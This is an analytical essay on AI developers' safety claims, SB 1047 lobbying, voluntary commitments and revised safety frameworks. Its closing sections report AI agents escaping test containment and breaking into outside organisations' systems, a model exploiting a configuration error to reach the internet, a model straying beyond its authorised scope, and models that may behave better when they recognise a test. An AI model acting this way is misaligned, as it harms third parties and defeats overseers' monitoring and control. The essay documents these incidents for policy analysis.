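The rating for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's risk report on that model. A model can behave better without getting a lower risk rating. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless or destructive actions than Opus 4.7, refused fewer harmless requests, and was much less likely than any previous model to leave flaws in code unreported. Anthropic still did not change its rating of overall risk.

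Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 30 June reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was more capable than earlier Sonnet models and had a higher alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 24 July compares Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but higher than before Mythos Preview.

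In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argued that capabilities were improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk would keep rising. He added that the lack of a disaster so far was only modest evidence of safety. Anthropic's risk ratings support part of this argument. They rose with Mythos Preview, when capabilities jumped, but Anthropic did not raise them again for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. A category as broad as "very low" could hide either a gradual increase in risk or a decrease.

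The ratings are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and outsiders cannot calculate them from the test results. A company has an obvious reason to call its risks very low, but it may also benefit from calling a model unusually dangerous, since that advertises the model's capabilities. However, if Anthropic believed that better behaviour was enough to show that a model was safe, it had little to gain from reporting that its best-behaved model was also its riskiest.

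Even the good results on behaviour are uncertain. Anthropic found "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, in Opus 4.8. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make the measured failure rate too low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, praised the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argued that some of its reassuring conclusions relied on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings had put in doubt. It concluded that Anthropic was more confident in some of its verdicts than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

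## Did developers say that newer models were safer when they opposed SB 1047?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the main trade associations did not claim in their letters on SB 1047 that newer models were safer than older ones. Reporters quoted no such claim from Meta's and Google's letters. The letters dealt with who should regulate AI, whether safety science was mature enough, whether the dangers were real and what the bill would cost. When opponents mentioned safety, they usually meant companies' practices or the limits of current models.

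### How the August amendments changed the bill

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The bill would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, guard against dangerous capabilities and prevent theft. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down in an emergency. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that developers could design the details of the protocol themselves within these broad requirements.

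Meta and Google at first left most of the public argument to trade groups. Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* that the two companies began writing to legislators themselves in June. In mid-August, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill with major changes, many of which Anthropic had requested.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | After them |
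|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs; also covered models given further training with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same main threshold; a company that trained someone else's model further became responsible for it only if it spent more than $10 million |
| Safety and security protocol | Filed with the state, with a certification under penalty of perjury | Published with sensitive parts removed; no perjury penalty |
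| Shutdown ability | Required before training began | Kept, for models in the developer's control |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even without harm | Same percentages, but generally only after harm |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models |

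For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the fines would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* described them as penalties for violations after harm had occurred. The state's Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a violation before harm occurred.

The new standard of care focused on the developer's conduct rather than the result. "Reasonable assurance" had required a developer to have enough evidence that its safeguards would work, while "reasonable care" required it to behave as a careful company would. Brookings noted that this second standard already applied to AI developers in ordinary injury lawsuits.

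The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, set up accreditation for auditors and issued guidance. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency would have kept some of this work and could have set binding requirements for auditors. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal.

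Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote before these changes, and the Assembly then removed some of the provisions they objected to. OpenAI, NetChoice and Newsom responded to the amended bill. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024).

### OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to Washington

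Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. He wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. He said that federal agencies had the expertise to manage these risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

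A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, had made the same argument in May. It told a state Senate committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately.

Kwon mentioned OpenAI's own safety work only once, and briefly. He wrote that the company had "signed on" to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said included voluntary commitments, and that these had "reinforced our existing practices". He confused the order with the commitments, since companies do not sign executive orders, though earlier in the letter he had correctly placed the commitments before the order. He did not describe the practices or argue that they made the bill unnecessary. He cited the commitments to show that federal work was under way.

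That federal work was a poor substitute for the bill. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had proposed bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but he described the three he named as support for the US AI Safety Institute, wider access to research resources and education about AI. He mentioned no duties for developers in these descriptions. The executive order was also vulnerable because the Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal it. The Markup reported that Wiener gave this as one reason for passing a state law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

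Anthropic agreed that federal agencies might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the new board, but he objected to a state running such a system and did not identify any duty that OpenAI would find unreasonable.

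OpenAI's position was partly consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for federal rules. But he also suggested licensing, which would have been more demanding than SB 1047. In a letter to Lofgren defending the bill, Wiener (2024) called licensing "overly invasive" and pointed out that Altman had recommended it.

### Was safety science too young for detailed rules?

In its first letter, on 23 July, Anthropic reported that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches. It called the policy an "effective means of managing the risks" and a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It argued that if Anthropic could follow such a policy, the law could require other large developers to have one. It did not cite its own practice as grounds for an exemption.

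The evidence that the policy worked was limited. Anthropic had judged its own performance, the policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic thought most systems could not yet cause catastrophic harm. If the two models could not cause such harm, their launches showed that a company could run the tests, but not that its safeguards would contain a dangerous model.

Anthropic opposed detailed rules, citing problems with its own policy, which it said had proved ambiguous in use. It called AI safety a "nascent field" in which best practices were still a matter of research. It feared that state agencies would "simply be wrong about what is actually effective", leaving companies to follow rules that cost money without preventing disasters.

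It therefore proposed an approach it called deterrence. A developer would have to publish a protocol and be truthful about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic explained the proposal by comparing AI with a laptop. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would not hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to avoid destructive acts, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. Anthropic thus used the possibility of making models safer as a reason to give developers more legal responsibility.

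Deterrence is weaker when the harm is very large, because a developer might be unable to pay for the damage. Anthropic wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would also harm other people.

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected in a letter of 25 June that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). He added that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also complained that a lack of standard metrics would make audits difficult for both auditors and companies.

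Lofgren gave this argument more authority because she was the senior Democrat on the House science committee and was not writing for a company, although she represented part of Silicon Valley. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener on 7 August that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". Developers did not yet have standard evaluations to confirm that a system could cause critical harm, and she doubted that rules based on such tests would protect the public. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August.

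If Meta and Lofgren were right about the tests, no company could have reliably shown that its latest model was less capable of helping to cause mass casualties. Refusal rates of the kind Altman gave senators in 2023 would not have shown this either. The argument that safety science was immature therefore conflicted with any claim that newer models were known to be safer in the sense relevant to SB 1047.

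Lofgren overstated one point when she wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. NIST had not issued final guidance, but it had published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models in July. Wiener cited the draft as evidence that standards were emerging, and wrote that if legislators waited for complete clarity they would never pass anything. In its floor alert, the California Chamber of Commerce cited the same draft as evidence that the federal government was acting and the state did not need to.

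By 21 August Anthropic believed the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. It still considered the science immature, but now also saw this as a reason to legislate, because the bill would push companies to invest in safety research and not only in more powerful models. It thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

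In its second letter, Anthropic also cast doubt on claims about companies' safety practices in general. It wrote that some developers had no safety protocol and others had been vague about theirs. It added that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or test results, and that the public and legislators had no way to check. Anthropic considered the bill's requirement to be honest about these matters a major improvement with very little downside.

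Anthropic remained concerned that the agency's powers over auditors were ambiguous, that the Attorney General could still go to court before any harm had occurred, and that developers had too little time to report incidents. It had asked to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days.

### Were the dangers theoretical?

NetChoice and seven other groups made the clearest claim about model limits when they asked Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms it covered theoretical and cited research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore posed no existential threat to humanity.

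This was a weak reply to SB 1047. The bill mainly addressed people using AI to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, which are both far short of human extinction. A model could help with such an attack using knowledge from its original training, without learning anything on its own. Users could also change its behavior by training it further.

The Chamber of Progress, a trade association that signed the same letter, was more dismissive. In its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, policy director Todd O'Boyle accused legislators of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

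Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination. She preferred other California bills on deepfakes and election advertisements, which had "a firmer evidentiary basis", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Wiener replied that legislators could do both. About 30 AI bills were still before the legislature, and he wrote that some companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those.

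Wiener answered the charge that the risks were hypothetical partly by referring Lofgren to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and Amodei's Senate testimony. In these, the two companies had said that their models might provide help with biological and other weapons. Altman had cited the same card to senators as evidence of how often GPT-4 refused disallowed requests. The card also reported dangerous capabilities, so Wiener could use it to support regulation.

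Supporters of the bill sometimes claimed more than this evidence showed. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". In its card, OpenAI was more cautious about what GPT-4 could contribute to making a weapon.

Nobody had caused mass casualties with a language model by August 2024, so NetChoice was right about what had happened so far. But the bill was meant to prevent such an event, so its supporters needed evidence only that future models might be capable of causing one. Anthropic reported that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts suggested that serious misuse might be possible within perhaps one to three years. It gave Newsom no test results to support this, so outsiders had to take the forecast partly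 on trust.

### Start-ups, liability and openly released models

Andreessen Horowitz argued against the bill mostly on grounds other than model safety. The firm, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that the bill would burden start-ups, expose their founders to perjury charges and help China catch up. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it interfered with interstate commerce.

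The dispute over the perjury penalty was already heated. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter from the investment firm Y Combinator claiming that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this false, because the penalty was for lying about a model's design or testing. Andreessen Horowitz raised a more reasonable concern, that company officers would have to certify uncertain judgements about risk and might fear prosecution if they left one out. The amendments removed the penalty within three weeks of Wiener receiving Andreessen Horowitz's letter.

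The firm's evidence that the bill would cover start-ups was weaker. It wrote that some start-ups had received well over $100 million from investors to train their models, but the bill's threshold was the cost of training a single model. It also counted at least three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, including GPT-4 and one of Meta's Llama models. But that lower threshold applied to companies that further trained a model the bill already covered, and these three had reached it in their original training.

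Andreessen Horowitz added that existing law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker. The main purpose of SB 1047 was to require developers to find out whether their models would help an attacker, which those laws do not do.

Meta's chief concern was openly released models. According to Korte and Gardiner, Sherman argued in his letter that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent. He warned that companies would then stop publishing their models and that start-ups relying on them would lose access. Meta had a direct interest because people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times.

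Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's staff in June. According to Korte and Gardiner, she argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. The Markup reported that Google also predicted California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The reference to known risks suggests that Google thought the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers. Google did not claim in either statement that its models or practices were safe.

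A state Assembly analysis of SB 1047 listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Transformer found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple all lobbied against the bill or belonged to an association that did, but noted that members do not always share an association's views.

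The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce focused mainly on liability. In its floor alert, it compared the bill to a law that would make engine designers guarantee that nobody could build an unreasonably dangerous product with their engines. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees". This was an exaggeration by then, because the amended bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

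The coalition had a stronger argument about further training. A third party could take an openly released model and train it on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. After the amendments, a third party that spent more than $10 million on this would have become responsible for the result. If the third party spent less, the original developer could still have been sued, and removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. The original developer's liability would have depended on what a court considered reasonable care for a company that could not recall its model.

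The floor alert mentioned safety practices only when it noted that many coalition members had signed the White House commitments. The Chamber presented this as support for a national approach. It did not say that its members had kept the commitments or that their models had become safer as a result.

### Wiener's reply that companies had already promised the tests

The voluntary commitments were more useful to Wiener than to his opponents. He told Lofgren that the "heart" of SB 1047 was to make the largest AI labs carry out safety evaluations they had repeatedly promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. He wrote that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". Lofgren had also objected that the tests were not yet possible, and Gandhi answered that leading labs had already agreed to do them.

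Wiener's argument was strong on the testing requirement. A company that was already testing its models for catastrophic capabilities would have had to do little more to meet it, and a company that was not could hardly object that it had never agreed to test. But Gandhi's reply did not fully answer Lofgren, because a promise to attempt a test does not prove that the test is reliable.

The bill also went beyond the companies' commitments. It added annual outside audits, fines, court orders and whistleblower protections, and it required cloud computing companies to collect information about customers who bought large amounts of computing power. A company that intended to keep every commitment could still have had reason to oppose these provisions.

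Wiener had another reason for wanting a law, which applied even if companies were behaving well in 2024. The Markup reported that he told legislators in hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they would face. A good record of voluntary testing would not have resolved this concern, because new managers could abandon the tests.

Some of the developers' own staff supported the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier that year, told the news outlet CalMatters that when money, power and reputation were at stake, he did not think the company "should be trusted to follow their own procedures". According to The Markup, he also alleged witnessing a breach of those procedures in 2022. Asked about his comments, an OpenAI spokesperson said company policy protected employees' right to raise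 issues. After OpenAI opposed the bill, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, the former colleague who testified to the Senate that September, published a letter criticising its position.

About 120 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, later signed a statement in favour of the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. The statement shows that some people with inside knowledge disagreed with their employers about whether a law was needed, but the signatories were too small a fraction of the companies' staff to show what most employees thought.

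### The reasons Newsom gave for his veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he did not claim that newer models were safer or mention the companies' voluntary commitments or safety frameworks. He rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

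Governor Newsom objected to how the bill selected models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous as the largest or more so. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same point in its floor alert. If the point is correct, it is as much a reason to cover more models, or to choose them by their capabilities, as to veto the bill. Covering smaller models would have increased the burden on start-ups, which many of the bill's opponents already considered too heavy.

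Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. Microsoft and Mistral had made a similar argument in Europe the year before. It is just as weak here when the danger comes from capabilities that a model acquires in training.

Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their capabilities were developing, and he pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. His reasoning was closer to Lofgren's argument that the science was undeveloped than to any developer's assurance about safety. He did not say what evidence would be enough. After the veto he convened a group of experts to advise on the question, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

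## Were the voluntary practices that developers cited kept?

In the dispute over SB 1047, OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce cited the White House commitments, and Senator Wiener replied that nobody could enforce them. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of most of what they had promised, but many other signatories published little. OpenAI and Anthropic also rewrote their safety frameworks to take into account competitors with weaker safeguards. In 2026, AI agents being tested at both companies broke into outside organisations' systems.

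### What companies promised at the White House and in Seoul

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made in July 2023. The companies promised to red-team major new models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using independent experts as well as their own staff. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model, and to publish a report on each significant new model that included their safety tests. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

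The commitments' promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a model from a company slightly behind its rivals. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations dealt with substantially the same issues, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

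Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

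This promise was stronger than any of the eight made to the White House because it could have stopped a product. But each company still set and applied its own thresholds, and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers. They answered each question for all 16 signatories using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

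The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that lobbied most visibly on frontier models therefore did better than most. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

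| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because Palantir's score on that commitment is 0% in the text and 100% in the table. Protecting model weights was the weakest area on either average. The high score for labelling is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks automatically.

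The low score for red-teaming is the most relevant to the lobbying record, because testing was the practice that developers cited most often. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

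A company could score zero without having broken a promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, apart from the commitment on public reports. A company may also have good reason to keep details of its security secret. But Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had publicly met each security criterion, so others could probably have disclosed more.

The method could also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies wrote about themselves, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. OpenAI scored 67% on protecting model weights, missing only the point for a programme to detect insider threats. William Saunders had described that type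 of weakness to senators, but a study based on company documents could not have confirmed his account.

The study also could not show whether the commitments had changed what companies did. OpenAI was already red-teaming GPT-4 before it signed, so part of its high score reflects work it would probably have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been kept and require companies to publish it.

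### Missing and late safety reports

Public reporting is the easiest commitment to check, since a missing report is evidence that the commitment wasn't kept. By the end of 2024, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models that met the study's criteria. Microsoft had not, although its president had told the Senate about its "rigorous testing" in 2023. Some of the other companies could argue that the wording of the July commitments didn't cover their models, which were well behind the frontier.

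Even the companies that usually published reports sometimes published them late or not at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI promised, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The model may have been outside that promise, but when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, GPT-4.1 was among the most likely to comply with malicious requests.

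Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. But people were already using the model during those weeks, and the label did not make it less capable. In both cases, the company decided which releases required a report.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. The second version (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025) focuses on three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

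Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a response to changes in the field and set four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

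Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. A reasonable argument for it is that OpenAI's restrictions may prevent little extra harm if a dangerous system is already available elsewhere. But several companies could reason this way in turn, each pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. A group of its safety staff reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and its leadership makes the final decision.

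The update also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would manage that risk through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. A legislator who had relied on the 2023 framework to cover political manipulation would have had to check those other policies 16 months later.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

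The policy's main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety. Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company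 to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic abandoned some of its promises but kept its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. It promised to report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. It also promised to delay development if it had a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would do the same if all the competitors with such models had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched. It listed new safety goals but made no binding commitment to meet them.

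Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments by revising the policy, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

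The earlier text partly supports him. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced an escape clause through the older versions. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The pledge was therefore conditional by then, but the condition was in a footnote that many readers missed. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

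They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They said the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also noted that the change had not weakened any protection already in place. Still, they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The new risk reports depended heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, and outside review was required only in narrow circumstances.

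Anthropic changed the pledge before it had to act on it, so it never openly refused to pause when the old policy required it to. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had agreed there not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and it now promised to delay only under certain competitive conditions. But the commitments did allow companies to revise their approach with a public explanation, which Anthropic gave.

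During the debate over SB 1047, Wiener had warned that future managers under pressure for profits might abandon voluntary tests. Anthropic continued to test its models, but it withdrew its policy's strongest promise 19 months after praising the policy to California legislators, under the same chief executive. This weakens the case of anyone who treated such policies as a reason not to legislate. It does not undermine Anthropic's own case, because Anthropic had cited the policy as a model for legislation, not a substitute for it. One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A law that covered every developer would remove much of that difficulty.

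### Agents that escaped their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

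On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. Meta revealed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

These were failures of containment, the practice of keeping a model under test away from outside systems. OpenAI's monitoring also failed, since the victim reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the companies were red-teaming their models for cyber capabilities, as they had promised, when the agents got out.

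The White House commitments did not mention containing models during tests. The Seoul commitments came closer, since companies agreed to assess and manage risks throughout a model's life, including during training "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so a less capable model could escape from a test without OpenAI breaking that rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

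Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Spreading the work across teams does not necessarily weaken it, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was still giving its safety work sufficient resources, as it had promised in Seoul.

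### Paused training and a shelved release

After the July attack, OpenAI took steps that delayed its work and cost it money. It paused some work on models that could run code or reach the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August the company also paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model that might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, until the work met stricter security controls. The Astra pause was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

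On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework to make it stricter, and that the company said this was not only a response to the Hugging Face attack.

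The new controls did not prevent a second escape, about ten weeks after the first. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI's own monitors detected the escape, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

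OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. EconoTimes reported that the company wanted more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer putting a voluntary safety practice ahead of a product launch.

The pauses also count against part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. OpenAI stopped important work without waiting for competitors to do the same, and remained one of the leading developers. But the two pauses with known dates lasted about two weeks or less, so they do not show that a company would stop for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic feared.

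In November OpenAI gave more details of its new system. It said it now monitored every internal use of its models that involved tools, and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also had teams of models try to break out of its test environments, though it did not claim that these were impossible to breach. Outside parties tested its most capable models, but the figures on monitoring came from OpenAI.

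Disclosure worked unevenly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted to embarrassing incidents, and METR's investigation gave the public an account of the July attack that did not come from OpenAI. But EconoTimes reported in November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which he said its agents had escaped from testing environments. He asked a court to order safeguards. If his count is right, the attacks and pauses that made the news were a small part of what happened.

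## Which binding rules did developers later accept, and on what grounds?

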